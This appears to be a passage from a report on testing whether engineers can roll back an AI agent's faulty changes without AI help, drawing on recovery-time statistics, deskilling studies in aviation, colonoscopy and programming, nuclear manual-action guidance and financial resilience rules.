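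Neither experiment timed a rollback, so the percentages can't be converted into minutes. But the results give a reason to run two kinds of AI-assisted drill. In some drills the assistant would give correct advice, and in others the organizers would plant a plausible mistake, such as a recommendation to restore the wrong snapshot. The observer would record when someone first doubted the advice and how long it took to undo the damage. She would report times for the two kinds of drill separately, because an average of fast successes and slow failures could look much like the time without AI.

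### Why a few recovery times make an unreliable average

Most recoveries are fairly quick, but a few take many times longer than usual, so the distribution of recovery times has a long right tail. This happens because recovery time can't be less than zero but has no upper limit. A recovery can take very long if, for example, a password fails, a backup turns out to be empty and the only person who understands the database is unavailable.

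ClickHouse, a database company, gives an example of three incidents in a quarter that last 45, 20 and 250 minutes. Their average is 105 minutes, which isn't close to any of them. Without the longest incident, the average would be 32.5 minutes.

Suppose nothing about the company changes, and every later quarter also has three incidents, each equally likely to last 20, 45 or 250 minutes. There are 27 equally likely combinations. In eight of them (30 percent of quarters), no incident lasts 250 minutes and the average is 45 minutes or less. In seven (26 percent), at least two incidents last 250 minutes and the average is above 170 minutes. A manager could therefore congratulate the team one quarter and investigate it the next because of chance alone.

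With more incidents and more possible durations, it is easier to have a computer draw thousands of random combinations, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a report Google published in 2021, Davidovič used such simulations to examine mean time to recovery (MTTR), the average that many companies use to judge whether their incident response is improving. He concluded that MTTR and similar statistics are "poorly suited for decision making or trend analysis" when applied to incidents in live systems.

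A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the standard deviation of the recovery times, which measures their spread, is as large as their average. If a company compares n incidents before an improvement with n incidents after it, the random error in the difference is about:

√(2 ÷ n) × the average recovery time

With ten incidents on each side of the comparison, the random error is 45 percent of the average time, so the company could not detect a real improvement of 10 percent. To reduce the error to 5 percent, it would need about 800 incidents on each side. Few companies have that many serious incidents, and their systems would have changed completely by the time they had collected enough.

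Some engineers have concluded that companies should stop using recovery times altogether. *Measuring Incident Duration*, a later analysis that also uses Monte Carlo simulation, argues that this goes too far. It examines how many incidents are needed to detect a change. De Vesine and Luck, engineers at the monitoring company Datadog, agree that MTTR gives false insights for rare events, but point out that engineers can't just tell managers not to measure and have to offer an alternative.

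Drills avoid part of the problem because the organizers choose the fault, so the times should vary less than those of unrelated incidents. Comparing each team with itself removes some of the remaining variation. The company also mainly wants to know whether people can finish within 4 hours, and may not be looking for a 10 percent trend. Even a single drill that took 9 hours would be informative.

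With so few results, it is best to print all of them. Rootly's *Incident response metrics*, a guide from a company that sells incident software, recommends giving the median (the middle value) and the 90th percentile next to the average. The median is useful even for five drills. If they took 95, 110, 120, 160 and more than 240 minutes, the median is 120, but nobody can calculate the average without guessing when the last team would have finished. The 90th percentile needs many more results, because with five drills it would add little to the longest time.

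### Published times for human-only rollbacks

We have no published time for a human-only rollback to compare with the invented company's 180 minutes. Neither Krishnan's account of Google's DiRT exercises nor the reports on the Missouri airmen give recovery times. Silatani's experiment was closer to a controlled test, but the talk is mainly about how some incident managers differed from others.

Older incidents can provide a few real recovery times, because engineers then had no AI agents to help them. But GitLab's data copy in 2017 took 18 hours mostly because of slow disks, so a company with faster disks would learn little from it about its own staff. If companies start to publish drill results, they should include the rules for starting and stopping the clock, the number of people, the permitted tools and the time for each phase. Other companies could then see whether a slow result came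 from the people or from equipment such as disks.

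## Who takes the test and how their skills fade

The invented company's 180-minute result applies only to the four people who took part in the rehearsal. If one of them wrote the rollback script, the company has learned little about how a rollback would go while she is on holiday. The same four might also do worse a year later if an agent has handled every restore in the meantime.

### What a pass by each crew supports

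| Who takes the test | What a pass supports | What a failure supports |
|---|---|---|
| The plan's author | The plan works for someone who already knows what it means | The plan is probably wrong or too slow |
| The best engineer | One person, at least, has the skill to do it in time | Probably nobody on the staff can |
| A volunteer team | Some group of staff can do it | Less confident colleagues probably can't either |
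| A randomly chosen on-call shift | An ordinary shift has a fair chance | At least one shift that the company relies on can't do it |

The plan's author and the best engineer are good choices for a first test because a failure by either suggests a problem with the plan. If the best engineer needs 6 hours, the company should change the plan before testing anyone else. If an agent wrote the plan, the nearest equivalent to an author is the engineer who approved it, and she may know little more about it than a stranger.

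Volunteers are probably better than average at working without AI, since people who rely on it heavily tend to avoid such tests. Suppose 12 engineers at the invented company take turns on call and only three of them can restore the database without an agent. Of the 495 possible shifts of four, 126, or about a quarter, include none of the three and so could not restore the database without an agent. If the volunteers for the drill were those three, the company would not learn about this problem from the results.

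One pass by a random shift is also weaker evidence than it seems. In this example, a random shift would pass about 75 percent of the time, and three independently drawn shifts would all pass about 41 percent of the time. Drawing a date from the real schedule is better than drawing four names, because the schedule may put the newest engineers on at weekends or pair the same two people every time.

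### Nights, absences and contractors

The rehearsal's total of 180 minutes depends on all four people answering the phone. With three, correcting the 120 remaining records would take 60 minutes instead of 45, and checking the services would take about 10 minutes longer, for a total of about 205 minutes. With two, those jobs would take 75 minutes longer than with four, and the total of 255 minutes would exceed the 4-hour limit even if people worked as fast at 3 a.m. as in the afternoon.

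A fault at night may also go unnoticed for longer, because fewer customers are awake to complain. The manager who can order a rollback may be asleep, and a supplier's support line may be closed. Organizers can imitate some of this in a daytime drill by forbidding calls to anyone who would be unavailable at night. At least one drill should still take place at night, with time off the next day, to test how people perform when they have just been woken up.

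Google's DiRT exercises kept experts out so that others had to manage without them. A smaller company may not know who its indispensable experts are. The organizers could privately ask each participant who they would call first if they got stuck, then make the person named most often unavailable. An observer would write down every question the others wanted to ask that person, because the answers probably belong in the runbook.

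Contractors are easy to overlook because they aren't on the on-call list. Suppose one of the 40 services belongs to an outside firm, which holds the only account that can correct the service's access records. Four employees could repair the other 39 services and still not finish the rollback. If the contract gives the firm 4 hours to respond, the company's whole recovery time objective (RTO) could pass before the firm starts work. The organizers should include the contractor in the drill and call its emergency number at the hour when they would need it. They should also ask whether the contractor can do its part without AI, since it may use the same AI provider as the company.

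Nobody seems to have published a comparison of different crews doing the same rollback, so this advice is based on reasoning about the task. There is better evidence on how skills change, but all of it comes from other kinds of work.

### Three abilities

A rollback can require three abilities, and a crew may have one without the others. The simplest is carrying out known steps, such as running the script and working through the records it leaves. The second, which is harder, is diagnosing an unfamiliar fault, such as a script that stops halfway. The third is understanding a system that an AI built or changed, for example knowing which of the 40 services keep their own copy of a customer's access.

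The first two abilities can fade if people stop using them. The third may never have existed, since an agent can change how the services exchange records without any engineer learning how they now work. Refresher training is meant to restore what people once knew, so it may not help here. A drill with a good plan and a familiar fault mostly tests the first ability, so a company that runs only such drills could pass them all even if its engineers lack the other two.

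### Pilots flying without automation

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 volunteer pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varying how much automation they could use (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, but only two said they ever practiced with both the autopilot and the flight director (which shows pilots how to steer) turned off.

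The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. Without either aid, they left the assigned course once in 48 assignments during arrivals. They did much worse at keeping track of the flight without the flight computer, when they had to navigate by radio beacons. All of them had learned to do this, but none had practiced it recently. Fifteen of the 16 could tune the beacon, and 15 could fly to it. But four failed to set the final approach course, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the whole task without a significant error.

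The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then introduced three failures. When an altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 checked it against the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Pilots who said they practiced such problems in their regular training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures.

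Engineers may get worse at following known steps as well as at diagnosing problems. The hand-flying skills in this experiment were scanning instruments and moving controls, and the closest equivalent in a rollback is probably typing commands. Following a backout plan is more like the navigation task, which also had written instructions. Four pilots failed to set an approach course that was printed on their charts, and four missed descents to altitudes they had just read aloud. These pilots had trouble keeping their place in a procedure while the situation changed, and a team with a clear plan could have the same trouble.

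The experiment doesn't show how much skill the pilots had lost, because nobody had tested them before they began using automation. The pilots also had less help than usual, since the copilot carried out instructions but offered no advice, whereas a rollback team can stop and talk, and has hours rather than minutes.

Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Following what the automation does may help preserve the skill, or inattentive pilots may simply be worse navigators. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. If the first is right, engineers should follow an agent's restores closely instead of waiting for the result.

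### Doctors examining patients without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced these tools in late 2021 and then used them on some days but not others.

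The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the following three months, they did so in 22.4 percent of 648 examinations done without AI. The fall of 6 percentage points has an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

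The study compared records from before and after, so something other than the use of AI may have changed. Poland had suspended its national screening program, and the centers did almost twice as many of the examinations under study in the second period. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the study had no data on how long they spent on each examination. With the AI on, the detection rate in the second period was 25.3 percent, lower than the rate without AI a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less attentive without it, but a change in patients or workload could also explain part of the drop.

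A later trial in Norway did not find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
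|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was the improvement among inexperienced doctors while they had the AI. The apparent lasting gain in their later rate of 36.3 percent almost disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor did each examination. Some of these doctors did few examinations in the last phase, and they were gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss.

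*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a medical journal editorial, describes another reassuring study, in which Okumura and colleagues found no decline in examinations without AI over three years at one center. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The researchers included developers of the AI system. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the evidence on skill loss inconsistent, which seems fair.

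Pedersen and colleagues point out that timing might explain why their result differs from the Polish one. They tested doctors who had permanently lost access to the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. But the invented company's engineers, like the Polish doctors, would have no time to readjust, because they would use an agent every day until the night it failed.

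Spotting a growth on a screen is still a narrow task that a doctor repeats many times a week. It is more like noticing an odd entry among the 120 records than planning a restore, so we can't use the 6-point fall to predict how many rollbacks would fail. Results also varied widely between doctors. Of the six experienced doctors in Norway, three had lower rates after the AI period than before it and three had higher rates. Some of that variation is chance, but it is another reason for a company to test its own people instead of assuming an average loss.

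### Learning a system with AI help

Pilots and doctors had mastered their work before they got automation, but many engineers now learn new systems with AI assistance from the start. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomized experiment with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half of them could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

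The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz, a gap that Shen and Tamkin report as 17 percent, and was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and explaining errors), where a gap is most worrying for a rollback. The group without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them unaided, which probably taught them something.

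In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, an engineer's critique of the experiment, Goedecke objects that many participants retyped the AI's code by hand, which hid a speed gain of about 25 percent among the others. He also points out that the assistant ran on GPT-4o, which was already an old model. His more important argument is that someone who learns less from each task may still learn more overall by finishing more tasks. That could be true of general knowledge, but a rollback requires knowledge of the service that failed, and having shipped changes to other services may not help much. Goedecke agrees that people who hand the whole task to an AI learn less from it.

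The experiment measured learning within about an hour, so it can't show whether skills fade over months. It also used a chat assistant rather than a coding agent. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent and comes closer to the third ability. In that experiment, 54 computer science students built a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. One group used an agent that edited the code directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

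The people who used the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what a particular piece of it was for. The gap appeared in three of the four types of question, but not in questions about what would happen if the code changed. Being able to review each edit and read the agent's summaries evidently wasn't enough to prevent it. Both groups then had to add features with only the chatbot. The agent's users did slightly better, but they had started from better code, and once the researchers adjusted for that, they did worse than the other group.

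Students with stronger backgrounds understood their code better in both groups, but among those who used the agent, stronger and weaker students produced equally accurate websites. A manager therefore can't tell from finished work which engineers could repair it, so choosing a crew by reputation is even riskier.

These were students working with a small program less than an hour old, and no group worked without AI. A company's engineers know their systems better, but those systems are far larger, and many changes may have come from agents working for someone else. Executives who spoke to Hindustan Times after Microsoft's November 2026 outage used the term "comprehension debt" for systems that change faster than anyone's understanding of them. They gave opinions, not measurements, and nobody had shown that AI-written code caused the outage.

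The invented company could use the same questions. Before a drill, each person on call would look, without AI assistance, at a part of the access system that an agent had recently changed. She would explain what it does and predict what would happen if one setting were different. An engineer who knows the code would mark her answers and check them on a test copy. This takes perhaps 15 minutes, and it may show that someone who seemed slow in the drill failed because she didn't understand the code.

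### The leftover problem

Automation usually takes over the routine faults first, leaving people with the rare and difficult ones. InfoQ describes this "Leftover Principle" in its report on AI and incident response. As a result, engineers get less practice.

Suppose the invented company has 50 faults a year and four of its 12 engineers respond to each, so an engineer works on about 17 a year on average. If an agent handles the 45 routine faults, she works on fewer than two. AI may also increase the number of changes, and therefore the number of faults. With three times as many faults and the same share left for people, she would work on five difficult faults a year.

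The company could easily misread its own records after an agent takes over routine faults. If a routine fault takes people 30 minutes, a hard one takes 4 hours, and one fault in ten is hard, their average recovery time would rise from 51 minutes to 4 hours as soon as the agent took the routine ones, even though nobody had become slower. To find out whether skills have faded, the company has to compare times for the same kind of fault.

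People may also join after an AI has done much of the investigation, and so lack the context they would have gained by doing it themselves. To test this handover, a drill can start partway through the AI's work instead of from an untouched fault. In the invented company, for example, the agent's provider might go down when the agent has restored 400 of the 1,200 records and left no clear account of which ones. The crew would then have to establish what state the records are in before doing anything else.

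None of this proves that agents make companies worse at recovery overall. If an agent reverses 45 of 50 faults in minutes, customers may be much better off even if people take longer to reverse the other five. The leftover problem still matters for the faults that people must handle, so a human-only test should include some of them. Casner and colleagues' finding about familiar training exercises suggests changing the fault each time, so that staff don't memorize one repair.

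### Using AI to train the crew

AI could also help more people become able to respond. A junior engineer can ask an assistant why a restore needs a particular step, at any hour and as often as she likes, without taking up the only database expert's time. An agent could prepare a different set of damaged records every week for staff to practice on.

Some evidence suggests that how people use AI affects how much they learn. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, seven participants asked the assistant only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors. They averaged 65 percent on the quiz and took 22 minutes. Four who had the AI write everything averaged 39 percent and took 19.5 minutes. Two who had it write the code and then asked it questions about that code averaged 86 percent. These groups are tiny. The participants also chose their own methods, so the better learners may have been more curious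 or capable to begin with.

Software designed for teaching may do better than an ordinary assistant. In an experiment described in *AI Cosmos* (2026), learners who used such software had immediate gains about half a standard deviation larger than those of learners with a plain assistant. Its advantage over an AI set up to act as a teacher was smaller and could have been due to chance. The experiment compares one kind of AI help with another and doesn't show how much people remember months later.

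Other results suggest that AI can help more people respond without increasing the number who can respond alone. Inexperienced doctors in Norway found more polyps with AI but had no clear advantage after it was gone. Weaker students with a coding agent matched stronger ones but understood less of what they had made. If the invented company judged its junior engineers by their work with AI, it might add them to the on-call schedule and make rollbacks without AI less likely to succeed.

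No published trial seems to have trained operations staff with AI and then tested them on a rollback without it. The company could try this on a small scale. Six of its 12 engineers might practice with an AI tutor for a month, while the other six practice with the runbook alone for the same number of hours. The company would then test each engineer individually on a new fault, with AI off, and test them again three months later to see what they had kept. Groups of six are too small to detect a modest difference, but the company would at least learn which engineers can restore the database alone.

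## What should count as a pass

A company should decide what counts as a pass before the test. If it waits until afterwards, a rollback that took 4 hours 10 minutes may look close enough to a 4-hour limit, especially to a manager who has already told customers that the company can recover without AI. Nobody seems to have published a pass rule for human-only rollbacks, so the one below is a proposal. It borrows heavily from how US nuclear plants test manual emergency work.

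### A rule for one test

| Condition | Pass | Conditional pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct state | Every affected record is right and nothing else has changed | Not possible | Any record is wrong at the final check |
| Data loss | Within the recovery point objective (RPO) | Not possible | Beyond the RPO |
| Time | Within the recovery time objective (RTO), with the required margin | Within the RTO, but with too little margin | Beyond the RTO |
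| Crew | An ordinary on-call shift, drawn at random and without warning | On-call staff who volunteered or had time to prepare | Someone outside the on-call schedule did essential work |
| AI | Nobody used it | Not possible | Anybody used it |
| Knowledge | The plan and runbooks contained everything the crew needed | They lacked a fact that most on-call staff know | They lacked a fact that only one or two people know |
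| New harm | None | A minor side effect that the crew noticed and reversed | Any harm on a list that the organizers wrote beforehand |

The whole test gets the result of its worst row, so a team can't make up for a wrong record by being fast.

Even one wrong record in 1,200 should fail a team, because a team that doesn't know its rollback is incomplete will tell customers that the problem is over. The company can define "correct" sensibly in advance. If a customer's payment records conflict, for example, her access record could count as correct once the team has given her temporary access and passed the case to a named manager, so that somebody knows the record is unfinished and who will finish it. If nobody can erase an effect, such as a wrong charge, the correct state includes the compensating action.

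A team that exceeds the RPO also fails outright, even if every record matches the snapshot. With an RPO of one hour, for example, a team would fail if it restored the 2 a.m. snapshot at 10 a.m. without recovering any later changes.

A team that used an AI for even one step has to repeat the test, although the company can keep what it learned about the other steps.

Unwritten knowledge is harder to judge because every plan leaves something out. If the plan doesn't explain how to open the database console, but all 12 on-call engineers open it every week, the team can still pass and somebody can add a sentence to the plan. A team would fail if it needed a fact that only one absent colleague knew, as GitLab's engineers did in 2017, because another shift might not have anyone to ask.

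The list of harms should include weakened security as well as damage to data. A crew might finish on time by pasting an administrator's password into a group chat or by switching off the log that records who changed what. Organizers who checked only the customer records could easily miss both.

A conditional pass should expire after a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, unless the company fixes the weakness and repeats the affected part of the test. Without an expiry date, people will forget that the pass was conditional.

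### Feasible and reliable actions in a nuclear plant

A fire in a nuclear plant can destroy the cables that operators need to shut the reactor down safely. For plants licensed before 1979, federal rules call for physical protection, such as a barrier that can withstand a fire for three hours. Some plants wanted to rely partly on operators who would walk to a valve or electrical breaker and work it by hand instead. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions in Response to Fire* (NUREG-1852, 2007) explains how the commission's staff can judge such requests.

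In this guidance, a manual action is feasible if people can complete it in the time available. One success in three attempts is enough to show that. An action is reliable if different crews can repeat it under somewhat different conditions with a high success rate, though the commission doesn't give a percentage. The invented company's 180-minute rehearsal shows that its rollback is feasible, but a second success by the same four people would not show that it is reliable.

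Most of the commission's criteria have a close equivalent in a rollback:

| What a plant needs | What the invented company needs |
|---|---|
| Enough time to diagnose the need, act and check the result | A total time, from the first wrong access to the last check, within 4 hours |
| Bearable heat, smoke, light and radiation | People who can work at night and from home |
| Equipment that still works and that people can reach | Accounts and consoles that the fault hasn't disabled |
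| Instruments that show the need for action and its effect | Alarms and checks that don't use a model |
| Communications that survive the fire | A telephone or chat service outside the failed system |
| Portable tools and protective gear in a known place | The saved list of old values and printed runbooks |
| Written procedures and training | A backout plan that staff have practiced |
| Enough people without conflicting duties | Four people who aren't also answering customers |
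| A demonstration | A human-only test |

Under the staffing criterion, a plant can't count the same person as both a firefighter and a valve operator during one fire. In the invented company, the most experienced of the four might expect to lead the repair, brief the managers and approve messages to customers. The company should either give her all three jobs during the test or permanently assign the last two to somebody else.

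At least one established crew demonstrates each action with the fewest staff the plant allows on duty. The plant chooses the crew at random and mustn't make the test easier, a practice the Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls "preconditioning". It can't limit the choice to the most recently trained crews or collect the tools in one place beforehand. If the plant's valve handwheels tend to be stiff, nobody should loosen one just for the demonstration. Likewise, a company testing a rollback shouldn't speed up a slow console or renew everyone's passwords the day before. Because announcing a test allows this kind of preparation, an announced test earns only a conditional pass under the rule above, however useful it is as practice.

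Plants also can't rely on an action until a crew has demonstrated it, and they generally can't rely on one at all if smoke could significantly affect visibility. The software equivalent of smoke might be a fault that disables monitoring. A rollback that the people on call completed with every graph working would be weak evidence that they could complete one when they couldn't see which services were granting the wrong access.

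### How much extra time to require

Even a realistic demonstration will usually be easier than a fire. The commission's examples of what can go wrong include locked doors, faulty radios, water on the floor and operators who are on the far side of the plant. People also differ in strength, memory and response to pressure. Plants could deal with those differences by having every crew demonstrate every action, but they can instead show that more time is available than the demonstrating crew needed.

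In April and May 2004, six experts met to estimate how much extra time would be enough. The commission was then planning a formal rule on manual actions, which it later dropped. In one exercise, the experts considered two operators who had to protect a cooling system by pulling breakers in two rooms and closing a valve in a third. They assumed the demonstration took 24 minutes, and their estimates for a real fire ranged from 28 to 46 minutes. They disagreed most about closing the valve, which took 4 minutes in the demonstration. Their estimates for that step ranged from 5 to 14 minutes.

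In another exercise, the fire had already closed three valves that the operators needed open. The experts added 11 to 28 minutes to a 32-minute task. After these exercises, they agreed that the time available should be at least twice the demonstrated time.

That factor of 2 is easy to misuse. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published it to illustrate how to think about uncertainty, and states that analysts don't always have to show a factor of 2. Six people chose the number by judgment, considering short physical tasks, nearly all of them within the first hour of a fire. They also assumed a demanding demonstration, in which operators start as far away as is reasonable and wear breathing apparatus if they would probably need it. A company that tests its staff on a quiet afternoon leaves out more of the difficulty, so it would need a larger factor.

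With a factor of 2, the invented company's team would have to finish in 120 minutes. Its actual time was 180.

### The invented company's 60 minutes

The time margin is the time available minus the time people need, so here it is 240 − 180 = 60 minutes. Whether an hour is enough depends on how much recovery time varies between attempts, which a single rehearsal can't show.

The company can still make an assumption and see what follows. Suppose recovery times have a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow the familiar bell curve. This gives the long right tail that recovery times usually have. Suppose also that the median is 180 minutes and the standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.35. About two-thirds of attempts would then take between 127 and 255 minutes. The share that misses the 4-hour limit is:

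1 − Φ(ln(240 ÷ 180) ÷ 0.35) = 1 − Φ(0.82) ≈ 21 percent

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ(0.82) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point 0.82 standard deviations above the mean. So about one attempt in five would fail, even though a typical attempt finishes with an hour to spare.

For 95 percent of attempts to succeed, the limit has to be 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. The median would therefore have to be about:

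240 ÷ e^(1.645 × 0.35) ≈ 135 minutes

The company could put this figure in its pass rule, which would require a margin of 105 minutes. The 180-minute rehearsal would then earn a conditional pass at best, and the team would have to save 45 minutes to do better.

The assumed spread of 0.35 doesn't come from data on rollbacks, and the answer changes a good deal with it:

| Standard deviation of the logarithms | Attempts over 240 minutes if the median is 180 | Median needed for 95 percent success |
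|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 8% | 173 minutes |
| 0.35 | 21% | 135 minutes |
| 0.50 | 28% | 105 minutes |

If the company made its recovery times more consistent, it could meet the 95 percent target with a much slower median. Checking the emergency accounts regularly might make the times more consistent, because a locked account can add an hour to some attempts. The nuclear panel's factor of 2 also looks reasonable in this model. With a median of 120 minutes and a spread of 0.35, about 2 percent of attempts would miss the limit.

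The calculation treats 180 minutes as the median, but the company has only one result. With a spread of 0.35, a team whose true median was 320 minutes would finish within 180 minutes one time in 20. With only three people, the earlier estimate of 205 minutes leaves a margin of 35 minutes.

### Where the time limit comes from

A company could turn a conditional pass into a full one by raising its RTO from 4 hours to 6. That would be legitimate if customers could tolerate 6 hours, but cheating if the company did it only to improve its test result. Financial regulation offers some guidance on how to set the limit.

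The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial businesses to withstand, respond to and recover from any disruption to their information technology, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*. The full text on EUR-Lex leaves each firm to set a recovery time objective (RTO) and a recovery point objective (RPO) for each of its functions. The firm must consider whether the function is critical or important and how its failure could affect the wider market. These objectives must allow the firm to meet its agreed service levels even in extreme scenarios.

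A few firms have a fixed maximum recovery time. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), which adds detailed rules to the Act, sets a 2-hour limit for the critical functions of central counterparties (text republished by Springlex, 2024). These firms stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee their trades. A central counterparty whose rollback took 180 minutes would miss the limit by an hour.

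DORA also requires firms to test their recovery plans at least once a year and after any substantive change to systems that support critical or important functions. They must periodically practice restoring backups, and when they recover from an incident they must check and reconcile the data. Advisera's *Article 25*, a copy of one of the detailed rules, adds that continuity tests must include procedures to verify that staff can respond to the chosen scenarios. Where relevant, those scenarios must cover the failure or insolvency of an outside technology provider.

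None of these provisions mentions AI or requires a test without it. A bank that rents an AI model for its recovery work would probably have to consider the loss of that provider. But it could prepare by paying for a second AI provider, and could then pass its test without showing that people can do the recovery without AI.

The UK's rules start with the harm a disruption causes. Since March 2022, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority have required banks, insurers and some other firms to identify their important business services and set an impact tolerance for each. An impact tolerance is the most disruption a service can suffer before the harm becomes intolerable, and it always includes a length of time. Firms had until March 2025 to show that they could stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. The scenarios they have to consider include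 corrupted data, the absence of key people and the loss of outside services. The 2022 rules don't single out AI or require a test without it either.

An impact tolerance applies to the service that a customer uses, whereas an RTO often applies to a single computer system. If payments depend on three systems that must recover one after another, and each has an RTO of 2 hours, all three could meet their RTOs while customers wait 6 hours. The invented company avoids this problem because its 4-hour limit covers customers' access across all 40 services.

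### Running for 72 hours without AI

Some people who work on AI safety favor a broader test, in which an institution must show that it can run for 72 hours without AI while under stress. In a version for chemical plants, managers would measure how long staff take to bring a unit safely under manual control, with an example target of 30 minutes. They would also track the error rate without AI and the share of staff who have taken part in a drill.

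This standard concerns continued operation and a rollback test concerns repair, so a company could pass one and fail the other. The invented company's staff might be able to process new access requests by hand for three days but not find and reverse the agent's 1,200 mistakes. Or they might complete the rollback in three hours and then fall far behind on new requests, if an agent normally handles those. A company that suspends its agents after a fault needs both abilities, because the suspension may continue long after the repair.

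The share of staff who have taken part is useful to report alongside the test result, because no single rollback test can measure it. But the 72-hour proposal is less precise about what counts as success. It relies on a hypothetical exercise, leaves each organization to choose an acceptable error rate, and doesn't specify how many successful drills would be enough.

### What repeated passes prove

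Suppose a rollback has the same chance of success, p, every time. The chance of n successes in a row is p^n. If p is low, a long run of successes would be a surprising coincidence. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of p that would make the run less than 5 percent likely. The lowest value that remains is the 95 percent lower bound on the success rate:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Passes with no failures | Lower bound on the success rate |
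|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

These are not estimates of the actual success rate. A team that has passed once may well succeed 99 percent of the time, but a single pass can't rule out a success rate of 10 percent. At four tests a year, 59 passes would take almost 15 years. If one of the tests failed, the company would need 93 tests in total to support the same claim.

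Recovery times can provide more information than passes alone. If the company accepts the lognormal model and a spread of 0.35, four tests with a geometric mean (the fourth root of the product of the four times) of about 101 minutes would support the claim of 95 percent success as strongly as 59 passes without recorded times. But this relies heavily on the model, which does not account for problems such as an empty backup. An empty backup could turn a 2-hour rollback into an 18-hour one, and four ordinary drills would probably not reveal how often that happens.

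The formula for passes has its own assumptions, which drills rarely meet. The tests have to be comparable, but a sensible company repairs its plan after each one, so the tenth pass may be for a plan that barely resembles the original. The crew also learns from each drill, and ten passes by the same four people are weak evidence that other shifts would pass.

The tests also have to be independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chance of passing another. A shared cause can break this assumption. If every crew uses the same emergency account, all of them will pass while it works and all will fail once it expires. Organizers can also bias the results by postponing a drill whenever the database expert is ill. Each postponement may be reasonable, but the company's record will leave out the days when the expert was unavailable.

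Most of these problems make people look more reliable than they are, so the table is most useful for rejecting claims that are too strong. Five passes can't support "we are 95 percent certain to recover" even if the company ran every test perfectly. For most companies, a generous time margin and a random choice of crew will be more practical than trying to collect 59 passes.

### Testing plans when an AI writes a new one for every change

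A nuclear plant can examine its manual actions in detail because they change slowly. *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, one plant's evaluation using the commission's guidance, is in its ninth revision and has 98 pages, including photographs of the equipment and sketches of the fire areas. Nobody could evaluate backout plans that thoroughly when an agent writes a new one with every change.

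Suppose the invented company's agents write 200 plans a month, and two of them cover changes as large as the one that affected 1,200 records. A random sample of 20 plans would miss both large ones 81 percent of the time, so the company should test every plan that covers a large change before the agent makes the change, and sample only from the rest. The two extra tests a month take work, but it seems reasonable to delay two large changes until people have shown that they can undo them.

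The remaining 198 plans probably use a much smaller number of methods. Many may restore one setting from a saved value, while others redeploy an older version of a program. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission allows one demonstration to represent several actions if the plant can justify treating them as similar in steps, timing, location and surroundings. The company could group its plans by method, system and the permissions people need, then test the hardest plan in each group, usually the one with the most records or the most manual work. A plan that doesn't fit any group needs its own test.

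Grouping depends on somebody's judgment about which plans are alike, and an agent's plans may look more alike than they are. Two plans could both include the step "restore the saved values" although only one includes the location of those values. Testing a random sample of plans within the groups can catch such mistakes. If 10 percent of the plans are unusable without AI, a sample of 10 has a 65 percent chance of including at least one unusable plan, and a sample of 29 has a 95 percent chance. The company should draw the sample after the agent has written the plans, because engineers who know which plans will be tested may take more care over them.

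Most of the sample doesn't need a full rehearsal. The step-by-step review can cover all 200 plans, since it takes little effort, and a cold reader can check perhaps 20. The company can reserve timed tests for the large changes and the hardest plan in each group. If a sampled plan fails, the company should doubt the whole group until it knows why, because correcting only that plan would leave the same flaw in the plans nobody checked.

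### Events that void a pass

A pass applies only to the plan, system and people tested, and all of these change. Some changes call for a full retest, but many need only a smaller check.

| Event | Why the old result may no longer apply | Smallest useful repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody changes the plan, the script or a runbook | The crew followed different instructions | A cold-reader check, plus a timed rehearsal if the script or the order of steps has changed |
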